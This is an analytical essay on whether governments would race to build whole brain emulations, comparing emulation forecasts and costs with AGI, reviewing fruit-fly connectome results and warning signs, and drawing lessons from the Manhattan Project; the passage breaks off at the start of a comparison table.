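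Nobody knows how much data it would take to build emulations that learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that scientists worked out how the timing of spikes strengthens or weakens one type of synapse from a few hundred recordings. Fitting detailed models of single chemical pathways took thousands. Nobody has tried to learn the complete rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has somewhere between 100 and 1,000 types.

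A million measurements might be enough if researchers could study each type separately, but 100 million or more could be needed if the types affect one another in complicated ways. The analysis estimates that ten billion measurements would cost $500 billion to $1 trillion. An official could get a rough estimate of what an extra billion dollars would buy in AI, but almost no estimate of what it would buy in emulation.

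### Advanced AI will probably come first

The available forecasts for emulation differ in what they date as well as in how their authors reached them.

| Source | Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | first human emulation | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | judgment about costs and laboratory work |
| Sandberg | technology for human emulation | 50 percent chance by 2064 | simulation using ranges he considered plausible |
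| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | human emulation, if AGI comes first | six months after AGI at the earliest, probably more than a year | sum of the laboratory steps |

If somebody first emulates a brain of under a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one for tens of billions. He warns that costs could easily be ten times higher. The kind of emulation a state would want may also come later than his date, since the 2026 analysis takes him to mean a generic brain that cannot learn.

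Forecasts for AGI are much earlier than those for emulation. The 2026 analysis forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. In 2025, Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an introductory page, reports that researchers tend to expect AGI to come by a route other than emulation. Even the latest of these AGI dates, the mid-2040s, is slightly before Schons's optimistic date for emulation.

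A decade ago, it was less obvious whether brain emulation or other human-level AI would come first. Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumed that emulations would arrive before other machines as capable as people, but AI has since advanced much faster than that assumption allowed.

One weakness of these forecasts is that they assume emulation will stay a small field. The 2026 analysis concedes that spending on the scale of AI's would bring emulation considerably sooner, but considers such spending unlikely. So emulation is distant partly because nobody is racing for it. But money could not remove every delay. Schons emphasizes that the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, that chemistry sets the pace of many of them, and that some take years of practice to do well.

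If the forecasts are right, AGI would give a rival a digital workforce years before brain emulation was ready, so a government that fears such a workforce should worry about AI.

### Could emulations compete with AI?

It would matter less that emulations arrive late if they could do something that AI could not. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that emulations would be too expensive and have no skill to justify the cost.

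The 20,000 chips that would run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 copies if the models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 chips each. A current model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. An emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, so its memo would cost roughly a million times more.

Emulations could not make up for this with speed. The computer has to update every neuron once every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At five times natural speed, it has 20 microseconds for each update, and calculating the neurons' behavior takes about 11 microseconds. At ten times natural speed, it has only 10 microseconds, which is too little for the calculation alone, and the chips also need time to exchange signals.

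The strength of this argument depends on whether engineers can compress an emulation. They might train a smaller network to imitate it, much as AI companies distill large models into cheaper ones. The analysis cites a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that $10^{15}$ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's abilities. The full emulation would use 300 to 1,000 times as many. At the analysis's prices, a network that efficient would need about eight chips and cost about $15 an hour, provided its memory needs shrank as much as its computation. It would then cost about as much to run as a current AI model, and much less than a human professional.

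Nobody knows whether such compression is possible. The author thinks it might work for the next few seconds of a person's behavior, but is much less confident about months or years, during which people learn and change their minds. To collect suitable training data, engineers might have to run the full emulation for months or years of subjective time.

Even a successfully compressed emulation would have to compete with AI systems that engineers can freely redesign. A faithful copy must keep the brain's inefficiencies, including the effort it spends on running a body. The author therefore concludes that emulations would be valuable only for work that requires a human mind or a particular person's mind.

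The estimates are rough. The author used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the calculations and the writing. The figure for worldwide spending on basic neuroscience is $0.5 billion a year in one place and $2 billion to $4 billion in another. But even if the cost gap were a tenth of the estimate, emulation would still be much more expensive than AI, unless compression works.

A different objection comes from a commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, who suggests that a human mind might have abilities that current AI lacks and would need in order to keep improving itself. A single emulation could then be worth far more than thousands of AI models. This is possible, but the argument gets weaker as AI systems learn to do more kinds of work. A government would also be betting tens of billions of dollars that AI will not gain those abilities during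 the decades it would take to build an emulation.

### Have officials heard of it?

There doesn't seem to be any survey of what officials know about brain emulation. Most may not have thought about it seriously, because the field is so small. AI is more familiar to them, because they can try a chatbot on a phone.

But ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. IARPA's and DARPA's brain research has presumably put some defense and intelligence officials in contact with scientists who know about emulation, but the officials funded what they thought would be useful sooner.

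Ideas about the brain can also reach the top of government quickly. Marblestone and Payne's brain-mapping proposal influenced a White House plan in less than a year. In a comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, someone who had some part in the proposal mentions that the White House cited it and hopes that it was wise. A similar essay about emulation might influence policy within a year if it interested one official. That official would still have to explain why the government should pay for something that earns little money before it is finished and will probably arrive after AGI.

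### Partial emulations could feed the AI race

States that want better AI might still start racing to develop most of what an emulation needs. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives the fullest argument that work on emulation would speed up AI.

To emulate a brain, researchers have to solve many separate problems, some much easier than others. They will solve them one at a time over many years, producing partial brain emulations and tools for making more. Before they finish, an AI developer could take whatever works, fill the gaps with machine learning, and train the mixture to be useful, whether or not it resembles a person.

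For example, somebody could enlarge an emulated mouse's cortex many times and train the result on human tasks. The essay's author fears that this would hasten dangerous AI, and therefore considers a project quite harmful if it solves between 5 and 95 percent of emulation's problems. The author also doubts that any project could keep its partial results from leaking.

One commenter expects a mouse connectome to add little, because tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse's cortex and a wiring map is a snapshot that doesn't show how the animal learns. Another points out that AI developers can read every internal value in their language models and still don't understand how the models produce their answers. A complete record of a brain might be just as hard to learn from.

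The essay's defender in the debate replies that if an emulation could do something AI cannot, researchers must have got that ability into a computer, and AI developers could then use it. This seems right for the last stages of the work, but it doesn't show that early results such as wiring maps would help AI developers. If emulations had no special abilities, AI developers would have little to take from them, but states would also have little reason to race for them.

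Research on brain emulation would probably do little to speed up AI, judging by history. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists 20 major innovations in deep learning, of which 13 owed nothing meaningful to neuroscience. Only two depended on it directly, the idea of a neural network and a 1989 design for image recognition. The paper estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day for each year remaining until AGI. It also considers the chance of a discovery about the brain that would bring AI forward by five years. If that chance were 20 percent each decade, the average gain would be a year per decade.

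Flourish's investors, who include Alphabet's investment arm GV, are betting on such a discovery. The startup says that a graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, according to SiliconANGLE. If Flourish found a design in brain tissue that made AI much cheaper to run, governments already competing over AI would have an immediate reason to want brain maps, recordings and models of neurons. A program that collected all of these for AI would complete much of the work needed for emulation, even if nobody in charge wanted to copy a human mind.

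### AI could make emulation cheap

AI could also help brain emulation. People spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing in the cubic millimeter of human cortex. At that pace, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that advanced AI will remove this obstacle completely.

AI could also reduce the number of experiments needed. Researchers can already simulate the chemistry of a synapse molecule by molecule, but each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Better algorithms might greatly reduce that cost.

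The remaining work would be mostly physical. Learning how neurons change would take 3 to 12 months. Testing the method on a mouse would take two to four months, and so would scanning a human brain. According to the analysis, the work would take about six months even if everything worked the first time, and the equipment would cost roughly $10 billion, about a fortieth of what US companies committed to AI infrastructure in 2025. A setback at any stage could stretch the work well past a year.

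Once it had sufficiently capable AI, a state could therefore go from no emulation program to an emulation in a year or two. But it would gain little by starting early. The analysis estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would shorten the work after AGI by only about a week, because the AI would redo most of what had been done. So a government that wants emulations has another reason to fund AI first.

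### What would change a government's calculation?

A product would probably do more than a scientific result to start a race over emulation. If Flourish or some other company sold AI based on brain maps, emulation research would begin to make money before a full emulation existed, and the companies funding it would give governments an industry to protect. A race would also become more likely if a model of an insect's brain learned predictably better as researchers added data, because officials could then estimate how much it would cost to emulate a mouse or human brain, and whether a rival could afford it.

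If a brain model could be compressed to run on a handful of chips instead of thousands, without losing its ability to learn, emulations would become affordable and copying a country's best engineers would look practical again. This would matter most if AI had stopped improving before it could do those engineers' jobs, because emulation would then be the only way to get a better digital workforce.

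The main powers could also agree to halt AI development because it had become too dangerous. The 2026 analysis gives only a 1 percent chance that countries would agree to such a halt and that emulations would also help with AI's dangers. But a government could want emulations for economic or military reasons whether or not they made anyone safer. One commenter argues that subsidizing emulation would be the safest course after a ban on AGI research. The essay's defender answers that emulation research is AGI research. Negotiators would have to decide whether a treaty should treat it that way. If they left emulation research out, a government that still wanted digital workers could pursue them legally.

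## Could a visible advance in brain mapping start a race?

Governments have sometimes changed policy within a year and a half in response to a scientific discovery or public demonstration, as they did after the discovery of nuclear fission, the launch of the Sputnik satellite and a computer's victory at the board game Go.

| Event | Government response | Delay | Who carried the message | Military use officials could see |
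|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | US uranium committee, October 1939 | 10 months | Leo Szilard, through Albert Einstein | a bomb that could destroy a port |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | US research agency ARPA, February 1958 | 4 months | radio, newspapers, Congress | missiles that could reach America |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | China's national AI plan, July 2017 | 16 months | television, scientists advising the state | help with command decisions |

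Fission needed the most explaining. Chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, but a bomb also requires each split to release enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. Experiments in Paris and New York showed in early 1939 that this was possible. The physicist Enrico Fermi told the US Navy in March, but it showed little more than polite interest. Leo Szilard, another refugee physicist, then drafted a letter that Einstein signed on August 2. It warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. An economist who knew President Roosevelt delivered the letter in October. Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. The crash program began about two years later, after British scientists calculated that a bomb could be light enough for an aircraft to carry.

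Anyone with a shortwave radio could hear Sputnik for themselves. The rocket that launched it was a version of the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile. The United States could respond quickly because it already had missile and satellite programs.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had no direct military use, but Elsa Kania found that Chinese military thinkers took its victory in a Go match as evidence that AI could help commanders plan. Two professors who advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that the match had made a deep impression on politicians. The match probably sped up a policy that was already being developed, since Chinese agencies published a smaller AI plan only two months later.

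These examples make government reactions look more common than they are, because people remember the advances that had large consequences. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning. Dolly astonished the public, but cloning had no obvious military use, and nobody claimed that a rival was about to clone soldiers.

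### What the fly results show

Brain mapping has had three well-publicized advances since 2024, all of them involving fruit flies.

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in a female fly's brain. Calling this a whole-brain map is a slight overstatement, because more than half of the brain's roughly 130 million synapses do not yet link two traced neurons. This is mainly because the software failed to attach fine branches to the cells they belong to. The map also omits electrical synapses, where current passes directly from one cell to another.

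Strong connections in this fly mostly matched those in an earlier partial map of another fly, so one map is useful for studying the whole species. The main exception was the mushroom body, which flies need for learning smells and where the wiring varied a lot. This is a problem for emulation, because the parts that differ between flies presumably store much of an individual's experience.

Researchers can predict some behavior from the map. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the Berkeley model that treats all neurons as identical. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neuron that raises the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100. So the wiring mattered here, unlike in Brunton's worm-fly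 hybrid.

They also checked 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91 percent were correct. That figure slightly overstates the model's skill. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time to see which would make a fly extend its proboscis. Only 14 did, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right 87 percent of the time. Their model was right 95 percent of the time and identified 10 of the 14. It did badly with inhibitory neurons, because its neurons are silent until something activates them, so there is no activity to inhibit.

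In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had put this model in a virtual body, as reported in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. However, the brain model only steers the body, while separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".

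Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They acknowledge that what the fly sees has little influence on what it does, and that learning and hunger are largely missing. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon showed that published models of a brain and a body can run together. This is useful engineering, but a government can learn very little from it about human emulation.

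The map of the male fly also covers the nerve cord, still joined to the brain, so researchers can trace a path from a sense organ to the neurons that drive a leg within one animal, instead of matching one fly's brain to another's cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports 166,691 neurons. Proofreading took about 44 person-years, and 40 percent of the detected connections have a proofread neuron at both ends.

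The main finding was about sex differences. The researchers matched 7,205 types of neuron that look the same in both sexes and found 114 that differ, 262 that only males have and 69 that only females have. Like the female map, the male map contains no recordings of neural activity.

### Games, jokes and no alarm

The data behind the male map were public well before they attracted wide attention. The preprint came out in October 2025, and the team released the finished dataset on June 8, 2026, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). People online took notice only after September 3, when the final paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, appeared in the journal Cell. A Google post about it drew 16.8 million views.

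Within days, programmers had the simulated fly playing video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a version of the shooting game Doom in which each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons and the resulting activity controls the game. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. In a similar demonstration, Super Mario kept walking into walls. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports demonstrations of parallel parking, bitcoin trading and slicing doner kebab.

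Mineault looked for the code for these demonstrations and found that most of those he could check do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer who made the fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said it was overtrained on one song and could not play others. Some programmers add a flexible learning system on top of the connectome, and others let training change the connectome itself. In both cases, the fly's wiring may contribute very little. Getting an unaltered connectome to sense and act by itself is still a research problem.

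Some people were uneasy, including Webb (2026), who felt that something was wrong about the hundreds of demonstrations, as he wrote in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*. But he thought the simulated fly was unlikely to be sentient and considered himself an outlier. In China, the reaction was also about games. The business site Huxiu filed its article under games and entertainment and told readers that nobody had copied a consciousness.

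No government seems to have publicly treated any of the three fly results as a security matter. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, called the male map "a win for neuroscience". *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the British government laboratory that helped make the map, emphasized the differences between the sexes. The White House plan of July 2026 proposed mapping small mammals' brains, but for medicine and AI.

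It is too early to be sure about the two results from 2026, since China took 16 months to publish its plan after AlphaGo's victory. But the map of the female fly's brain has been public for 26 months, longer than any of the delays in the table.

If officials do take an interest, AI may be the reason. Carlos Ribeiro, whose team worked on the male map, told Live Science that the fly's nervous system does sophisticated computing with few neurons and little energy, and might suggest ways to make artificial systems more efficient. Early results are mixed. According to Popular AI, an October 2026 preprint found that networks with the fly's wiring outperformed rewired versions on two artificial tasks, while another study found no consistent advantage on a different task.

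### What would be a real warning?

Three results would be much better reasons to worry than a fly playing Doom.

**A cheap mouse connectome.** A complete, proofread map of a mouse's brain for $100 million or less would show that mapping works at the scale of a mammal. The main number to watch is the human labor needed per neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that an earlier map of part of a fly's brain took 50 person-years for around 20,000 complete neurons, or 400 neurons per person-year. The rate was about 4,200 in their own project and about 3,800 in the male fly project, so improvement seems to have stalled, although the teams worked to different standards. At that last rate, a mouse brain would take more than 18,000 person-years, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace.

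Officials would probably notice an advance in brain mapping, because governments pay for much of the work and the price of mapping is easy to understand. But it would be the weakest of the three warnings, because nobody would yet know how to turn a brain map into a working model.

**An animal emulation that learns** would show that researchers were overcoming the most likely last bottleneck, brain modeling. To test one, researchers could train living flies and a fly emulation to avoid a smell, using an experiment the model's builders had never seen. Judges would then compare records of the movements without knowing which came from the real flies. The emulation would pass if they could not tell its movements from the flies' but could easily spot those of a version with random wiring. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested random wiring as a control in The Transmitter's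 article on the worm-fly hybrid.

A harder test would be whether the emulation had kept an individual fly's memories. Scanning kills the fly, so researchers would have to train it to avoid a smell before scanning it, then see whether the emulation avoided that smell without any training of its own.

Another laboratory should repeat the test, because exaggerated claims are likely to outnumber real ones. Suppose one announced emulation in 100 is genuine, a genuine one passes 90 percent of the time, and a false one passes 5 percent of the time. After one pass, the chance that the emulation is genuine is

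$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%.$$

A second, independent pass would raise it to about 77 percent.

Officials might easily miss a successful emulation of a fly. Headlines already announced an "uploaded" fly in March 2026, so a real one could look like old news. Officials would be more likely to notice an emulated mouse that learned its way around a maze.

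**A way to infer what neurons do from their structure** would be the most important advance, because researchers cannot record every neuron in a living human brain. With such a method, they could turn any sufficiently detailed brain scan into a working model, and progress could be very sudden.

Researchers have made some progress with flies. Turaga's talk *Simulating the brain and body of the fruit fly*, at the AI conference NeurIPS, described using the wiring of a dead fly to predict activity in a living fly's visual system. His team built a model from the connectome, or wiring map, assumed that the circuit's job was to detect motion, and trained the model's 734 unknown parameters until it detected motion well. Sebastian Seung says in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that work like this is the start of "an entirely new field".

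But the method depends on knowing what a circuit is for, and nobody could specify what most of a mammal's brain circuits are for. A real warning would be software that could take a scan of an unfamiliar mouse's brain and predict how its neurons had responded when the mouse was alive, without being told what each region does. Researchers could check an early version against IARPA's cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, which has both a map and recordings of neural activity.

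Few officials would recognize such a result on their own. It might appear as a technical paper full of correlation coefficients, or a company might keep it private. As with fission, a government would probably find out because a specialist understood the implications and knew how to reach someone powerful.

### Could a list of warning signs start a race?

An ambitious government could use a published list like this to decide what to fund, and an anxious one could panic when something on it happens. The history of fission gives some support to this worry. In early 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to keep their neutron measurements secret, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published theirs. Within days of the team's April paper, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a new explosive. Szilard's own warning then helped start an American program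 to build a bomb before Germany did, although Germany never came close to building one.

A list seems less dangerous in this case. Laboratories already announce their goals and prices, and any government capable of mapping a mouse's brain has scientists who know what is missing. The list would mostly help officials dismiss false alarms. If a minister had just seen a fly play Doom, an adviser could explain that the fly had not passed any blind test and that its wiring might not matter. Without agreed tests, the minister may hear mainly from founders and investors, who have reasons to exaggerate.

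The same tests would be more likely to start a race once something passed them. Scientists could reduce the risk by telling all governments about the result at the same time, perhaps through the International Brain Initiative, and by explaining how much work was left.

A method for inferring function from structure would be harder to handle, because publishing it would give every government the knowledge still missing for emulation. Its inventors could publish the test scores and keep the method secret, but then foreign governments would know that somebody else had it. It would be better to agree on how to handle such a discovery before anyone makes it.

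## How well does the Manhattan Project fit a crash emulation program?

A government that took such a warning seriously and wanted results fast would probably look to the best-known crash program, the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. The project is a fair model for the mostly industrial parts of emulation, such as imaging brain tissue and building computers, but a poor one for working out how to model the brain. By 1941 physicists knew most of what they needed to start designing a bomb, and nobody has comparable knowledge of brains.

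### What the money bought

The US Army took over the bomb work in August 1942, President Roosevelt gave final approval that December, and the first test took place on July 16, 1945. By the end of 1945, the project had spent $1.89 billion. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that about 80 percent of this went to the plants that made the explosive material, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

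| What the project paid for | Cost through 1945 |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | $478 million |
| Thermal diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | $16 million |
| Plutonium works, Hanford | $390 million |
| Heavy water plants, a backup for the reactors | $27 million |
| Los Alamos | $74 million |

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that works in a bomb, and it is very hard to separate from the rest because the two kinds have almost the same mass. Nobody knew which separation method would work best, so the project built plants for three. One pumped uranium gas through porous membranes, another sorted uranium with magnets, and the third used heat. Meanwhile, reactors at Hanford turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, which also works in a bomb.

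The three methods of enriching uranium were alternatives, but it turned out they could also be used together. The heat plant raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.7 to 0.86 percent (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*), but the other plants could enrich its output further.

The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or one American in 250. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20 percent a month, and the project could keep replacing those who left because most of the jobs did not require knowing what the plant was for.

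Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost at $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money, depending on which prices one compares. But the economy was much smaller then, so the share of national income is a better measure of the effort. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts that share at 0.4 percent of GDP in the peak year, which would be roughly $120 billion a year in today's American economy.

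### What physicists already knew

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum for the British government. They had realized that a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode if it was larger than a critical size. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape before they can split another atom. A bomb could therefore carry two harmless pieces and push them together over the target.

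The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* describes most of the physics as "very safely established". It identifies one real uncertainty, the critical size, and says experimenters could settle it as soon as they had separated a little uranium.

Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams. The modern value is about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times as much, according to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. But the error only meant that a bomb needed more uranium, which a rich government could pay for.

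The memorandum led Britain to set up a panel of physicists, the MAUD Committee (1941), which reported in the summer of 1941. It estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235, that a £5 million plant could make enough for three bombs a month, and that the first material could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale.

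These estimates were also far too optimistic. £5 million was about $20 million at the time, and the gaseous diffusion plant alone cost some 25 times as much. Oak Ridge did not have enough uranium for a bomb until the summer of 1945. Still, the report gave officials something to decide on. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, received a draft in July 1941, days after an American review had disappointed him, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. In May, an American committee was still considering bombs that used slow neutrons, which could not have produced a proper nuclear explosion.

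The project also had to solve some hard scientific problems that nobody had foreseen in 1941. Reactor-made plutonium contains an isotope that emits neutrons spontaneously, and a gun would bring two pieces together too slowly to keep those neutrons from setting off the bomb early. In the summer of 1944 Los Alamos gave up on a plutonium gun and turned to using explosives to crush a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, and it had a working bomb within a year.

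A crash program can make discoveries under pressure, but the Los Alamos scientists had a clearer target than brain modelers have. They knew what the explosives had to do, and they could test them on balls of ordinary metal and measure how evenly each one collapsed.

### A race against a very small German program

Frisch and Peierls thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was already developing an atomic bomb, and they believed the only good answer was to have one too. A December 1942 report to Roosevelt, now in the National Security Archive, said the enemy's progress was largely unknown but suggested that Germany might have had a head start of up to a year.

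Germany's wartime nuclear program had barely begun. Popp and colleagues put its budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The electricity for one plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly twice that. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* gives a slightly lower budget and counts fewer than a thousand scientists. Germany produced too little uranium metal during the war to fill the small test reactor at Oak Ridge.

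Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried to build an atomic bomb. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks they did as much as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues think they never tried to build one, because nobody in Germany worked out how it would function. Without an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, the German army had no basis for spending billions. Both sides agree that Germany never started an industrial program.

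Germany spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which Albert Speer, the munitions minister, backed after concluding in June 1942 that an atomic bomb was hopeless. The rocket improved step by step on technology that already worked. Governments that put their money into deep learning today and leave emulation to a few hundred specialists are making a similar choice.

Some Allied scientists suspected that the German program was small. Peierls spent part of the war reading German physics journals and found no sign of a crash program. But the journals could have been deliberately misleading, and no careful officer would have relied on them for a decision that could affect the outcome of the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team called Alsos to investigate, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. By early December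 1944, the team had confirmed that Germany had no viable bomb project.

IEER, a research institute critical of nuclear weapons, points out that the American project then sped up. Only one scientist left at that time, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he writes that he had joined to deter Hitler and saw no reason to stay once Germany had given up its own bomb project. He had already heard Groves say, at a dinner in March 1944, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

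Rotblat asked other scientists why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The money already spent was probably another reason to continue. By the end of 1944 the project had spent $1.3 billion, about three quarters of what it would spend before Hiroshima. Stopping would have meant writing that off just before it produced anything. The MAUD Committee had also argued in 1941 that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, since no country would want to be without such a weapon.

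An emulation program would be even harder to stop than the Manhattan Project, which in late 1944 had little to offer except a bomb. If the feared rival turned out not to exist, officials could still point to the medical value of the brain maps and the commercial value of the emulations.

### What could a crash program speed up?

Imaging is the closest match to Oak Ridge. A state could build halls full of microscopes, train thousands of people to run them, and finish a scan much sooner than a university could. It could also buy storage for the images and chips for the model. If something went wrong in one hall, a second hall using a different method might make up for it.

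A state could try the same approach with brain modeling and fund several teams, each including a different amount of biological detail. How much this would help depends on what the teams have in common. Suppose that there is a chance $q$ that today's basic science is good enough, and that if it is, each team has an even chance of success. Then the chance that at least one of $n$ independent teams succeeds is

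$$P = q\,(1 - 0.5^{n}).$$

If $q$ is 95 percent, going from one team to four raises the chance of success from 48 to 89 percent. If $q$ is 20 percent, adding the same three teams raises it from 10 to 19 percent, and no number of teams can raise it above 20 percent. These odds are invented, but the bomb in 1942 was much more like the first case, and emulation today is probably more like the second.

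Failed attempts at emulation would also be less useful than those in the Manhattan Project. Slightly enriched uranium was worth having because another plant could enrich it further. But combining a brain model that leaves out neuropeptides with one that leaves out glia doesn't produce a model that works.

Emulation also involves more uncertainty than the atomic bomb did. Frisch and Peierls were wrong about critical mass by a factor of about 75. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows for between a million and ten billion measurements of neurons, a factor of 10,000.

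Recordings from living human brains would be scarce at any price. Surgeons normally put electrodes deep in the brain only when a patient needs them, and the best of these pick up a few hundred neurons out of 86 billion. A ruthless government could operate on people who did not need surgery, much as Manhattan Project doctors injected unwitting patients with plutonium, but the electrodes would still miss nearly all of the brain. The government would have to learn the rules from animals and from human neurons in dishes, and hope that they also held in living human brains.

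Hiring would be a problem too. Hanford could replace a fifth of its builders every month, but the emulation field has fewer than 500 people, and some of its techniques take years to learn.

A government that wanted to copy the American bomb program should therefore probably copy its first two years, when a handful of physicists found out whether a bomb was possible and roughly what it would take. The equivalent for emulation might be the fly project that Zanichelli and colleagues propose, which would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If complete maps and recordings were enough to emulate a fly, officials would have some basis for estimating what a mouse would take. If they were not, the government would have avoided a very expensive failure.

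That early period could also end suddenly. Frisch and Peierls seem to have written their memorandum in only a few days, and the physics they used was mostly public. If a person or an advanced AI found a reliable way to infer what neurons do from their structure, most of the remaining work would be imaging and computing. The Manhattan Project would then be a good model, and a state with money and microscopes could move fast.

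### What would a human brain map cost?

The map is the easiest part of emulation to price. In their IFP proposal, Marblestone and Payne expect that a mouse connectome could cost about $30 million in the near future. John Ngai of the NIH BRAIN Initiative writes that a human brain is roughly 1,000 times larger than a mouse's. If cost rises in proportion to size,

$$\$30\ \text{million} \times 1{,}000 = \$30\ \text{billion}.$$

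The brain map's cost is at the bottom of the range for the Manhattan Project in today's money, and the map would not include any recordings or a working model. But if the United States spent the same share of GDP as it did at the Manhattan Project's peak, the map would take only a quarter of one year's spending, so the country could easily afford it.

The true cost could be lower. Marblestone and Payne expect later brains to cost less than the first, because a project can keep using its equipment. Better software would reduce the human labor further. The lowest of the earlier estimates for a human scan was about $4 billion, using expansion microscopy.

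There are more reasons to think that $30 billion is too low. Nobody has mapped a mouse brain yet, and E11 Bio has also quoted $100 million for the first one, which would make the human figure $100 billion. Both human figures multiply the mouse figure by 1,000. That is roughly right for the number of neurons but too small for volume, which determines how much tissue the microscopes have to image. A human brain of about 1.2 liters has some 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, which would raise the $30 billion estimate to $72 billion.

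The labels may be a bigger problem. Researchers add genes to living neurons to make them produce E11 Bio's protein labels, and no existing gene therapy could do this safely throughout a person's brain. Without the labels, the software would make more mistakes. Human axons are also much longer than a mouse's, so there would be more chances for a mistake on each one.

The program would also have to store a huge amount of data. The images of the one mapped cubic millimeter of human cortex take up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain would take up about 1.7 million petabytes, unless the program deleted them as soon as it had traced them. NIH's mapping program is working toward a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain, but only a lower-resolution map of the human brain.

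### Is the Human Genome Project a better comparison?

Scientists who want brain maps usually prefer to compare brain mapping with the Human Genome Project, which read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Marblestone and Payne credit that project's success to clear milestones, industrial-scale machines and the open release of results. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, also suggests the genome project as a model, because it left tools and methods that others could build on.

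The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. It finished two years early and slightly under budget, while the Manhattan Project cost five times what Vannevar Bush had told Roosevelt to expect. Laboratories in six countries took part, and in 1996 the main ones agreed to post new sequences online within a day.

| | Manhattan Project | Human Genome Project | Human emulation today |
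|---|---|---|---|
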